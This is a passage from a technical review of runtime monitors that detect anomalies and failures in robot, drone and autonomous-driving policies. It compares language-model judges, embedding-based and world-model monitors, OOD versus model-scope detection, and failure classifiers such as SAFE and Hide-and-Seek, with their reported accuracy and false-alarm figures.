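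Sinha and colleagues tested the slow stage on written descriptions of unusual scenes around an air taxi, some dangerous and some harmless. When GPT-4 reasoned step by step, it selected a fallback in 89% of the dangerous scenes and 10% of the harmless ones. When it had to answer immediately, it selected a fallback in only 65% of the dangerous scenes. Llama 2 7B, a much smaller model, selected a fallback in 52% of the dangerous scenes and 46% of the harmless ones, which is close to guessing.

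### How newer models do on the same scenes

Sinha and colleagues also ran several monitors on the CARLA scenes from the 2023 study. They gave the two text embedding models, MPNet and Mistral, correct object lists from the simulator, while GPT-4 received lists from OWL-ViT.

| Monitor | Input | Anomalies flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, immediate answer | Text | 74% | 19% |
| GPT-4V, step by step | Image | 89% | 10% |
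| MPNet embeddings | Text | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings | Text | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings | Image | 86% | 5% |
| SCOD | Image | 40% | 6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Image | 40% | 13% |

GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did not need an object list and did better than GPT-4 with OWL-ViT's lists. The best result came from the embeddings of Mistral, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Mistral had the advantage of correct object lists and could compare each scene with ordinary ones, while the GPT models had to judge from general knowledge what was normal for this car.

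Even among the embedding models, there is a trade-off between accuracy and speed. On the drone's onboard computer, OWL-ViT and MPNet together take 53 milliseconds, while Mistral's embedding alone takes 320 milliseconds. But MPNet missed almost a third of the CARLA anomalies.

The slow stage takes much longer, averaging 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4, both queried over a network. In AESOP's flight simulation, Sinha and colleagues assumed that an answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds. The simulated drone reached the fallback chosen by the language model in all 500 scenarios, but that result depends on the assumption and does not measure whether the model chose the right fallback. Sinha and colleagues call for more work on that question.

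CLIP embeds images directly, so it needs no object detector and avoids the billboards that the detector hallucinated. But its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57% when the stored images came only from routes without any staged anomalies. CLIP's embeddings encode a scene's appearance as well as its meaning, so it flagged ordinary streets as anomalies when they were missing from the stored images.

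Driving monitors from 2026 also omit the object list. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes one built on Cosmos-Reason1-7B, NVIDIA's vision-language model for robots. The monitor receives a short sequence of camera frames and a prompt stating the rules for the scene, and may answer only "Normal" or "Anomaly". Short answers take less time, but GPT-4's results on the air taxi suggest they can also reduce accuracy. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (2026) presents a two-stage monitor and a set of generated test videos, but describes its evaluation as exploratory.

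### Training a model to follow the task

A robot arm can fail in an ordinary scene, for example by dropping the part it was holding. Sentinel's video monitor looks for such failures by asking a general-purpose model whether the robot is making progress. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically for this job.

RoboMonitor receives the written instruction and the last eight observations from two or three cameras. It outputs the current phase of the task (such as picking or placing), the probability that something has failed, and the probability that the task is complete. It needs no access to the policy, so it can monitor any kind of controller.

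Few robot recordings have labels for phases and failures, so the first training stage uses no labels. It uses 25 hours of recordings from policy development, covering 12 tasks and two types of robot. The network learns to predict the image features a short time later from the current images and the robot's position and commands. It also learns to infer the commands from the images before and after them, and to fill in hidden parts of the current image. This training is meant to teach the network how a scene changes when the robot acts.

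In the second stage, Ajith and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a small number of labelled episodes. They trained its predictions at every step of each eight-step window and penalised sudden phase changes and disagreement between overlapping windows. Applying the same procedure to Qwen3-VL, the vision-language model RoboMonitor starts from, cut the rate of spurious phase changes from 15% to 5%.

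The test set had 66 new episodes from four tasks that also appeared in the labelled training data. Average precision in the table is roughly the area under the precision-recall curve. Robometer is a model trained to judge task progress from robot trajectories, and Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a general robotics model that Google DeepMind released in July 2026.

| Monitor | Labelled episodes | Phase accuracy | Average precision for failures |
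|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMonitor | 52 | 93% | 46% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 52 | 89% | 59% |
| RoboMonitor | 100 | 94% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 100 | 92% | 68% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | A few in the prompt | 75% | 33% |

RoboMonitor was best at recognising the phase with either number of episodes, but with 52 episodes it was clearly worse than Robometer at detecting failures. This is possibly because recordings from policy development consist mostly of successes, whereas Robometer was also trained on failed trajectories. A monitor can therefore follow a task well and still be poor at detecting failures.

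Gemini did worst on both measures. It is a current model built for robots, so general models have probably not yet made specialised training unnecessary. But Gemini had only a few examples to learn from, and the test covered only four tasks.

Ajith and colleagues also let RoboMonitor trigger recovery moves on a real two-armed robot that packed reels into a box. There were 18 failures in 40 trials. The monitor detected 15 of them, and the robot recovered from 13 and completed 35 trials. The monitor never triggered a recovery by mistake, though zero false triggers in 40 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Each prediction took about 0.2 seconds.

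### Scoring an action before the robot takes it

RoboMonitor can detect a dropped reel only after the robot has dropped it. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict the failure from the action the policy proposes.

ReAP has two parts. The first is a detector that turns the current camera images into a compact representation and then into a risk score between 0 and 1. To train it, Liu and colleagues needed to know only whether each rollout had succeeded. Every image from a success gets the label 0. In a failed rollout of $T$ images, numbered from 0, image $t$ gets the label

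$$y_t=\frac{t}{T-1}$$

In a failed attempt, the label rises steadily from 0 to 1 because the first images usually look normal. This way, no one has to mark when the failure began, but the labels are crude. If the robot drops a cup a tenth of the way into a long rollout, the next image is labeled only about 0.1.

The second part predicts what the detector's representation will be after the robot carries out its next actions (ten in most tests). The same scoring layer turns this prediction into a risk. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

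Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with eight other monitors, including STAC, FIPER, RND and logpZO, in four simulated settings. Their main measure is a time-weighted balanced accuracy, which rewards early alarms. ReAP scored highest on it in all four settings, 2 to 8 percentage points ahead of the next-best monitor. Its ordinary balanced accuracy averaged 80%, but FIPER scored higher on this measure in two settings and marginally higher in a third.

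The prediction depends on the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues replaced the actions with those from another rollout of the same task, the predictor's time-weighted accuracy fell from 68% to 62%. Retraining the predictor without action information lowered its accuracy to 52%. But the full monitor, which also predicts ahead, scored only 1 to 3 points higher than the detector alone, so most of ReAP's accuracy comes from recognising failure in the current image.

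On a real two-armed robot, balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking up cubes, with 40 test rollouts per task. The program recorded the alarms without acting on them, so the test does not show whether they would have prevented any failures. The detector takes about 10 milliseconds, and the predictor adds 14 milliseconds to the policy's own running time.

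ReAP was less accurate on new tasks. When trained on seven of the ten household tasks in one benchmark, it had a balanced accuracy of 68% on the other three, compared with 77% when trained on all ten. RND scored 66% on the same unseen tasks, but ReAP's lead is much smaller than its 7-point variation between training runs.

### When the next image differs from the prediction

ReAP's predictor is a small world model, a network that learns how a scene changes over time. A monitor can also compare such a model's prediction with the next image and measure the error. Huang and colleagues' surgical monitor does this with the robot's commands as an input. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) does it from video alone, for a four-legged robot that reads gauges in industrial buildings.

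A pretrained network first compresses each camera frame into a representation $z_t$. From it, the world model predicts the next representation, $\hat z_{t+1}$. The error at that step and the score for the whole video are

$$e_t=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert,\qquad s=\max_t e_t$$

The score tends to be higher on unfamiliar videos, as with an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The alarm threshold comes from the scores of separate calibration videos, as in conformal prediction.

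With one model, a high error means only that the video is unlike the training videos. Ho and colleagues therefore trained two, one on successful inspections and one on known failures, such as a gauge that was partly hidden or seen from too wide an angle. Comparing their errors gives a classification:

| Error of the success model | Error of the failure model | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Success |
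| High | Low | Known failure |
| High | High | Anomaly |
| Low | Low | None |

The distinction is useful because the robot should respond differently to each result. After a known failure, it notes the gauge and returns later, but after an anomaly, such as a blurred view from too far away, it zooms in and tries again.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on 135 videos of about ten seconds each, from an office and an industrial site. The monitor counted an error as high if it exceeded the scores of 90% of the calibration videos. It correctly classified 91% of the successes, 92% of the known failures and 91% of the anomalies, on average a few seconds before a human observer could.

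These numbers depend heavily on the threshold. Raising it from 90% to 95% lowered the accuracy on successes from 91% to 76%, because a video counts as a success only if the failure model's error is high, and fewer videos meet that condition at a higher threshold. At the highest threshold tested, the monitor recognised no known failures or anomalies. Ho and colleagues compared the thresholds on the test videos, so the accuracy of about 91% is probably somewhat optimistic.

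Prediction error also measures how unusual a video is rather than how dangerous. Someone walking past the gauge might raise the error as much as glare on the glass would. In the live test, each classification took about three minutes, mainly because the robot sent its images over a network to another computer. That delay may be acceptable for reading gauges, but not for a moving arm.

### What the second model does not know about the policy

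A judge that understands the scene may still be wrong about what the policy will do. Elhafsi and colleagues tested this with CLIPort, a learned policy that moves objects on a table according to written instructions. The robot had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an extra object lay on the table. In half of the 500 simulated rollouts, that object resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head next to purple blocks. The judge, a language model, flagged 86% of the lookalikes and 16% of the other objects, and its decisions largely matched human judgement.

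Half of the 500 rollouts failed. The language model had raised an alarm in 52% of the failures and 50% of the successes, so its alarms were almost useless for predicting failure. A simple autoencoder did slightly better, raising alarms in 41% of the failures and 34% of the successes. The policy also fails about 30% of the time with no extra object on the table, often because the arm repeatedly reaches for an empty spot, which a sensible observer would not predict from the scene. The prompt's instruction to flag any resemblance "just in case" may also have contributed to the false alarms.

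The language model also could not replace a monitor of perception errors. On ordinary CARLA drives it raised an alarm for only 9% of the object detector's mistakes, while SCOD caught 80% at a similar false-alarm rate. A language model that receives a plausible but wrong list of objects cannot detect the error. Elhafsi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of monitor together.

A judge that takes the images directly as input avoids this problem, but it may fail on the same scenes as the policy. Many judges start from pretrained vision-language models, as VLAs do, and RoboMonitor's first training stage also uses recordings made for developing policies. The more the two models' failures overlap, the more policy failures go undetected. If a policy fails in 10% of scenes and the judge misses 10% of those failures at random, 1% of scenes end in an undetected failure. If the judge misses every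 failure because the same scenes cause both models to err, the figure is 10%.

The CLIPort results allow a rough check of whether the judge tended to overlook the objects that confused the policy. Among the rollouts with a lookalike object, the language model missed the object in 17% of the failures and 10% of the successes. The difference fits that pattern but could easily be chance. The two models also had little in common, since the judge read correct text descriptions and the policy used images. A VLA and a judge built on the same vision-language model could share more errors.

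## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the robot will fail?

A robot may handle a scene unlike anything in its training data, and an OOD alarm then interrupts a run that would have succeeded. It may also fail in a scene that closely resembles its training data, and an OOD detector then gives no warning. Similarly, for Gupta and colleagues' taxiing aircraft, some large perception errors were harmless and some small ones were not. Researchers on both sides accept that these mismatches happen but disagree about whether they are common enough to make unfamiliarity a poor basis for an alarm.

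### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, studied the question with image classifiers, where a prediction is simply right or wrong. Let $f$ be the network and $\Omega(x)$ the correct answer for input $x$. The model scope is the set of inputs that the network gets right:

$$D_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor should raise an alarm exactly when $x$ lies outside $D_f$, whereas an OOD detector should raise one when $x$ does not come from the training distribution. Two networks trained on the same images can make different mistakes, so their ideal OMS monitors can differ even though their ideal OOD detector is the same. The same algorithm, such as a Mahalanobis distance, can be used for both tasks, with only the evaluation labels changing.

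Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate monitors by the errors they catch, partly because nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. They brightened a set of test photographs step by step, and one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. At 80% accuracy, the images clearly differ from the originals, but the network still gets most of them right, so it is unclear whether a detector should flag them.

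A new object on the table doesn't guarantee that a robot policy will fail, because the policy doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of answers. An image classifier does, so it always mislabels an image that belongs to none of its classes, such as a frog when the only classes are "cat" and "dog".

### A perfect OOD detector still misses errors

For their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three standard image collections with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to fool a network. They tested each of the 27 pairings with two network designs, for a total of 54 cases.

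The researchers knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. Even when the OOD images came from new classes, this detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors, because the rest were on ordinary test images. With altered images and attacks, it caught a smaller share, and many of its alarms were for images that the network had classified correctly.

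The 93% also depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network gets 94% of familiar images right. If the test has 10,000 familiar images and 10,000 from new classes, the network gets 600 of the familiar images and all 10,000 of the new ones wrong, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of all errors. With only 100 images from new classes, the detector catches 100 of 700 errors, or 14%. A robot that spends most of its time in familiar surroundings is closer to the second case.

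Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 cases, and the ranking depended on whether the monitors were scored on detecting errors or OOD images. Outside-the-Box, which flags an image when its features fall outside the range of the training features, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors.

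Leaving misclassified training images out of Outside-the-Box's examples of normal input raised its average recall of errors from 75% to 77%, while precision stayed at about 68%. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a monitor that uses such images as examples of normal input learns to accept some errors.

### Finding the runway during a landing

A team that includes Guérin and Delmas has since applied the distinction to aviation. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in images from an approaching aircraft. They then tested three monitors:

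- An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the approach cone for which the engineers designed the system.
- An OOD monitor measures four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges) and rejects the image if any of them is extreme compared with the training images.
- An OMS monitor compares the network's last features with those from its correct detections in training.

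On 2,212 ordinary test images, covering 79 new runways, the network made an error in 20%. Dario and colleagues give each result as a share of all images. Dividing by the shares of wrong and right images gives these rates:

| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Right images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 23% | 20% |
| OOD | 20% | 19% |
| OMS | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

On ordinary images, the OOD monitor was practically useless for finding errors, since it rejected images at almost the same rate whether the model got them right or wrong. A more sophisticated detector might do better, because this one uses only four simple properties.

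Dario and colleagues then degraded the images with blur, fog, noise or extra brightness, at three strengths each. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images, and the OOD monitor rejected every image, including those that the network got right. In medium fog, the monitor rejected 76% of the images that the network got wrong and 79% of those that it got right. Across all 15 combinations of degradation and strength, the two rejection rates never differed by more than about six percentage points.

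The OOD monitor therefore detected the fog or the noise, but did not separate errors from correct predictions within either condition. Detecting the condition can still help when it makes errors likely. On a mixture of equal numbers of ordinary images and images with the strongest noise, the monitor caught 84% of the errors and rejected 34% of the images with correct predictions, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Yet its balanced accuracy was 51% on the ordinary images alone and 50% on the noisy ones alone. A test that mixes easy and hard conditions can therefore overstate how well an OOD detector identifies errors within each condition.

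The OMS monitor had the opposite weakness. Under the strongest noise, it caught only 6% of the network's errors and rejected 46% of the images the network got right, possibly because it checks the features of detected runways and has nothing to check when the network misses the runway. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out clearly degraded images with an OOD monitor and leaving the finer decisions to an OMS monitor. They accept many false alarms in heavy fog or noise because such conditions are rare, but they say the combined monitors reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

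Their ODD monitor is instead meant to detect when the aircraft has left the conditions its approval covers. Only 64% of the original training images met those conditions, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest. An OOD detector trained on the full set would have treated forbidden approaches as familiar. Engineers who want to enforce an approval's limits should therefore check those limits directly where they can.

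### Robot policies in changed scenes

In the most direct comparison for robot policies, Römer and colleagues tested velocity-field disagreement (VFD), their measure of how much two copies of a policy differ, against the OOD scores logpZO and RND. Averaged over Push-T, LIBERO-Plus and a real robot, the true negative rate was 81% for VFD, 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND. The two OOD scores therefore raised false alarms in more than 40% of successful rollouts.

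LIBERO-Plus changes one aspect of a scene at a time, so it shows where many of these false alarms came from. The policy, SmolVLA, succeeded in 79% of attempts at the unchanged tasks.

| What changed | Policy success | Failures caught (logpZO / RND / VFD) | Successes without an alarm (logpZO / RND / VFD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera view | 34% | 99% / 100% / 90% | 32% / 22% / 54% |
| Sensor noise | 37% | 100% / 100% / 94% | 31% / 33% / 66% |
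| Robot's starting pose | 39% | 99% / 99% / 91% | 49% / 46% / 65% |
| Background | 55% | 99% / 100% / 94% | 33% / 33% / 60% |
| Lighting | 60% | 100% / 100% / 94% | 27% / 29% / 66% |
| Object layout | 64% | 98% / 98% / 86% | 50% / 43% / 77% |

The OOD detectors caught nearly every failure because they raised an alarm in most rollouts. With a new camera view, logpZO flagged about 88% of all rollouts, and 66% failed. With new lighting, it flagged about 84%, but only 40% failed. An operator could hardly tell from the alarm rate that the robot failed much more often with the new camera view.

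The threshold may have caused some of these false alarms. Römer and colleagues set it using successful rollouts in unchanged scenes, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 10%. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but choosing it well would have required rollouts from the changed scenes.

The results were closer on the real robot, with new objects in the background:

| Score | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
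|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 90% | 49% | 70% |
| RND | 98% | 40% | 69% |
| VFD | 60% | 87% | 73% |

VFD raised far fewer false alarms but missed four in ten failures. On the task of putting a Lego brick in a drawer, logpZO had higher balanced accuracy, at 71% compared with 60% for VFD. So the evidence that OOD detectors raise too many alarms is much stronger than the evidence that VFD is a better failure detector overall.

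The test conditions in Push-T matched the training data, so it tests the other mismatch, in which the robot fails on familiar inputs. RND caught 15% of the failures and raised false alarms in 14% of the successes, which is no better than chance. A failed Push-T attempt may look much more ordinary than a dropped hammer, because the block is still on the table but in the wrong place.

### When failures are rare

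False alarms matter more as a robot becomes more reliable. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 attempts and fails in 50. Take logpZO's rates under a new camera view, a true positive rate of 99% and a true negative rate of 32%. The detector raises

$$0.99\times 50\approx 50$$

true alarms and

$$(1-0.32)\times 950=646$$

false ones. Only about 7% of the alarms come from a failing run, and the robot would stop in roughly 70% of its attempts. In general, if a share $p$ of runs fail, the share of alarms that are correct is

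$$\frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{p\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

where TPR and TNR are the true positive and true negative rates.

The example combines alarm rates from a difficult test with the failure rate of a much better robot. SmolVLA failed in 66% of attempts with a new camera view, and at that rate about 74% of logpZO's alarms would be correct. The 7% figure would apply to a policy that handles new camera views well but whose OOD detector still flags most of them.

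VFD would also raise many false alarms when failures are rare. Its rates under a new camera view give 45 true alarms and 437 false ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be correct. If failures make up 5% of runs and a detector catches 99% of them, its false-alarm rate has to be about 5% or lower for at least half of its alarms to be correct.

### Labels from the outcome of the task

*EqC* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) argues for labelling each rollout only by whether the robot completed its task. Calling a person to help with an unfamiliar scene is disruptive if the policy is handling it well. Robots also often fail in ordinary scenes because an object slips, something blocks the camera's view or small control errors add up. Under outcome labels, flagging an unfamiliar but successful run counts as a false alarm, so a detector does not score better just for recognising that a scene is new.

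Their own method monitors a policy that starts with a random action chunk and improves it in small steps, each of which should raise a learned score called the energy. The demonstrations determine how much the energy should rise, and the monitor raises an alarm if the actual rise differs too much from this for several planning steps in a row. On rollouts from ordinary LIBERO tasks and seven kinds of changed scene, it caught 78% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. Diff-DAgger, an earlier monitor that measures how well the policy's generated actions fit its training objective, caught 61% with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

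The comparison did not include an OOD detector, so Zhang and colleagues' objection to OOD detectors rests on reasoning rather than a direct test. Outcome labels also do not solve the problem of mixed conditions. π0, the policy that Diff-DAgger monitored, succeeded in 94% of ordinary rollouts but only 16% of those with a new camera view and 7% of those with a new starting pose. A rule that flags only the rollouts with either of those two changes would catch about 59% of π0's failures in Zhang and colleagues' calibration mix, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That is roughly as good as Diff-DAgger, although the rule uses no information about what the robot does.

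The rule does not explain how well Zhang and colleagues' monitor did. Their policy handles the two changes better, with success rates of 62% and 39%, so the rule would catch only 44% of its failures and raise false alarms in 19% of its successes. The monitor did far better, so it probably responds to more than the type of change.

Testing a monitor on new kinds of change can show whether it predicts failure or merely recognises the changes from its training. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) calls such tests necessary. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses classifiers to detect whether the initial scene has changed and identify which of seven known changes occurred, and a separate predictor to estimate the risk of failure. An operator could then learn that the lighting is unusual without assuming that the robot will fail.

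### The reply from OOD detection

OOD detectors have given good results with policies that learned only one task. In the FAIL-Detect experiments, for example, logpZO was most often the best score. A single-task policy has seen a narrow range of scenes and has little general knowledge, so a large change in the scene is more likely to make it fail.

Large pretrained policies can also fail often on unfamiliar inputs. *Failing Forward* (2026) tested π0.5, trained only on successful demonstrations, on three tasks with unfamiliar objects or clutter. The policy succeeded in 11% to 16% of the 75 attempts at each task. If a detector had predicted failure in every one of these scenes, it would have been correct about 86% of the time.

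The OOD detectors in Römer and colleagues' comparison may also have done worse because of the features they used. The logpZO and RND detectors for SmolVLA used features from the middle of the vision-language part, before the policy generates an action. *VLA-FAIL* instead measures distances between last-layer features and reports early and reliable detection when it combines these distances with its action detector. The two papers tested different policies and tasks, so it is unclear how much the choice of features contributed. But Römer and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against distances between last-layer features than against scores based on earlier features.

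Dario and colleagues would not call either of these an OOD detector, because they reserve that term for monitors that use only the input or other sensor data. They class any monitor that uses the model's internal features as an OMS monitor. Part of the dispute is therefore about terminology.

Another reply is that many false alarms can be worthwhile if a failure is very costly. Römer and colleagues' real-robot results allow a rough estimate. Compared with VFD, logpZO caught another 30% of failures but raised false alarms in another 38% of successes. Let a missed failure cost $C$ times as much as a false alarm, and let $p$ again be the share of runs that fail. If every correct alarm prevents the failure, logpZO is the better choice when

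$$0.30\,p\,C>0.38\,(1-p)$$

If 5% of runs fail, $C$ has to be more than about 24. Dropping a Lego brick is probably less bad than 24 interruptions, but injuring a person is far worse. If only 0.5% of runs fail, $C$ has to be more than about 250. The estimate also assumes that people keep responding to alarms, which they may not do when most alarms are false.

### What happens as policies improve

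As policies get better at handling new scenes, an OOD alarm should become a weaker predictor of failure. Zhang and colleagues' success rates for three policies on LIBERO-Plus allow a rough test of this. Suppose half of all rollouts take place in ordinary scenes and half in changed ones, and a perfect OOD detector flags exactly the changed half.

| Policy | Success, ordinary scenes | Success, changed scenes | Failures caught | Successes without an alarm | Balanced accuracy |
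|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77% | 16% | 78% | 83% | 81% |
| π0 | 94% | 54% | 89% | 64% | 76% |
| π0 with EqC | 94% | 66% | 86% | 59% | 72% |

The balanced accuracy falls as the policies improve, and the whole decline comes from false alarms. With OpenVLA, 84% of the alarms are correct, compared with 46% for π0 and 34% for EqC. Similarly, the OOD detectors in Römer and colleagues' results caught nearly all failures but also flagged many successes.

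Unfamiliarity is still a strong sign of higher risk. A changed scene raises OpenVLA's failure rate from 24% to 84%, a factor of 3.6. π0's rate rises from 6% to 46%, a factor of 8, and the rate with EqC rises by a factor of 6. The better policies rarely fail in ordinary scenes, so most of their failures happen in changed ones. An OOD alarm could therefore justify closer monitoring even when it is a poor reason to stop the robot.

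The improvement also varies greatly with the type of change. New lighting caused OpenVLA to fail in 92% of attempts, but π0 failed in only 20%. A new starting pose still caused π0 to fail in 93%. EqC reduced that to 61%, but it made π0 handle sensor noise and altered instructions slightly worse. A detector that just labels all these changes "unfamiliar" discards information that would help predict failure.

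Three policies in one simulated benchmark are not enough to establish a trend, and two of them are versions of π0. *Failing Forward* reports a similar result on other tasks. Average success across its three unfamiliar settings was 14% for π0.5 trained only on successes, and 58% for a modified version that also learned from corrected failures. If a detector flagged all of these scenes, the share of alarms followed by a failure would be 86% with the first version and 42% with the second, although the scenes were just as difficult for both.

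## Does a detector need examples of failure?

An OOD detector trained only on successes can score a new tablecloth and a slipping plate as equally unusual, because its training data don't show which unusual events lead to failure. A detector also trained on failed rollouts could learn to ignore the tablecloth, but someone has to collect those failures, and future failures have to resemble the collected ones.

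Xu and colleagues avoid failure data for both reasons, and *VLA-FAIL* also does without it. Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue for using failure data in *SAFE*. They point out that VLAs are constantly given new tasks and that recent VLAs typically succeed in 30% to 60% of attempts at them, so if a detector flagged every new task, 30% to 60% of its alarms would be false.

### SAFE: a small classifier on the policy's features

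SAFE combines a VLA's last-layer features into one vector $e_t$ per planning step. To get training data, Gu and colleagues run the policy on several tasks and record only whether each rollout succeeded. A small network then learns to give each step a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and the simpler version, SAFE-MLP, adds these risks up:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} r_\tau,\qquad r_\tau=\sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

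Here $g$ is a two-layer network, and $\sigma$ maps its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes $s_t$ towards its maximum, $t$, in failed rollouts and towards 0 in successful ones. The other version, SAFE-LSTM, uses a network with memory of earlier steps and outputs a single risk between 0 and 1. Either version typically trains in less than a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step. The alarm threshold varies over the rollout and is computed from successful rollouts, as in Xu and colleagues' work.

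The idea came from plots of the features. When π0-FAST, a variant of π0, failed at different simulated tasks, its features ended up in the same region, which Gu and colleagues call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. When OpenVLA failed, its features formed many small clusters, because the robot tended to freeze or shake in various poses.

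Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks in its training data ("seen") and on tasks held out of training ("unseen"). In simulation, they used three VLAs. On a real arm, they collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks. The table gives the ROC-AUC, which is the chance that a random failed rollout gets a higher score than a random successful one, so guessing would score 50%.

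| Detector | Simulation, seen | Simulation, unseen | Real arm, seen | Real arm, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-MLP | 81% | 78% | 87% | 64% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 82% | 77% | 77% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbour | 81% | 74% | 80% | 60% |
| logpZO | 80% | 71% | 64% | 52% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% | 76% | 54% |
| RND | 75% | 66% | 62% | 46% |

SAFE was barely better than nearest-neighbour distance on seen tasks in simulation. On the real arm, SAFE-MLP led by about seven points on seen tasks and four on unseen ones, but its score on unseen tasks varied by about six points between task splits. Gu and colleagues suspect that the real tasks, which included closing a door and unfolding a cloth, were too diverse for their failures to have much in common.

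A classifier could do well on these tests without detecting the robot's mistakes. The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failed one run to the time limit, so elapsed time alone would separate the two groups perfectly. Gu and colleagues therefore compared scores at the length of the shortest rollout of each task. A classifier might also learn which tasks or starting scenes are difficult. With π0-FAST in LIBERO, SAFE-MLP predicted 40% of the failures after the first step, when the robot had hardly any time to make a mistake. On the real arm, recognising the task would not have helped, because every task had equal numbers of successes and failures.

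### The normal steps in a failed rollout

SAFE labels every step of a failed rollout as a failure, but a robot may reach for a carrot and grasp it correctly before missing the bowl. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used GPT-5.2 to mark where the failure began in each failed rollout. Four people checked 76 of these rollouts, and 91% of their ratings agreed with the model. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tasks, failures began on average 40% of the way through OpenVLA's failed rollouts and 48% of the way through π0's. SAFE would label all the steps before those points as failures too.

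The running total in SAFE-MLP makes this worse. For a failed rollout with $T$ steps, the training penalty is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(t-s_t)=\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}(T-\tau+1)(1-r_\tau)$$

because each step's risk is part of every later total. In a rollout of 100 steps, the first step counts 100 times and the last step once. The training therefore pushes hardest on the early steps, which are the most likely to be normal.

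Wrong labels do not necessarily ruin a classifier, because successful rollouts contain the same normal steps with the opposite label. Suppose half the rollouts fail, and all rollouts look alike for the first 40% of their length. SAFE-LSTM's best output during that period is a risk of 0.5, which can still rise to 1 after a mistake and fall to 0 otherwise. With only a few hundred rollouts, however, a network may memorise irrelevant details of the failed ones, such as where a cup stood at the start, which is one reason to keep the network small.

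Marking the start of each failure by hand would avoid the problem, but the start is often unclear. A frozen robot may recover or stay stuck, and one that keeps missing an object has no single moment of failure. For their analysis of alarm times, Gu and colleagues told annotators to mark when they would have taken over from the robot.

### How Hide-and-Seek finds the informative steps

Hide-and-Seek needs only the outcome of each rollout. It assumes that at least one step in a failed rollout looks worse than anything in a successful one, and its training compares the highest scores in a pair of rollouts:

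$$L_{\text{inter}}=\max\big(0,\; m-\max_t s_t^{\text{fail}}+\max_t s_t^{\text{success}}\big)$$

The margin $m$ sets how far apart the two peaks should be. Suppose $m$ is 1, a failed rollout has the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, and a successful one peaks at 0.3. The penalty is then $1-0.8+0.3=0.5$. Training reduces this penalty by raising the 0.8 and lowering the 0.3. It does not directly raise the scores of the failed rollout's normal early steps.

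A second penalty applies within the failed rollout unless the average score rises by at least a set margin after the likely onset of the failure, which is marked by the sharpest rise in the score. In the example, the sharpest rise is from 0.2 to 0.8. The averages before and after the onset are 0.15 and 0.75, so with a margin of 0.5 there is no penalty. The researchers add this penalty only after 50 rounds of training with the first one, because the sharpest rise means little while the scores are still almost random.

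The estimated onsets were close to GPT-5.2's on average, at 42% of the rollout for OpenVLA and 47% for π0. Estimates for individual rollouts could still be far off, but training with GPT-5.2's onsets instead made little consistent difference to accuracy. This suggests that step labels may not be worth the effort of collecting for this purpose.

Giving every step in a rollout the same label, with other settings unchanged, lowered balanced accuracy by about 19 points for each policy. SAFE-MLP also does this, yet it was only 4 to 5 points behind Hide-and-Seek in the same benchmark. The 19-point drop therefore overstates how much whole-rollout labels harm a well-tuned detector.

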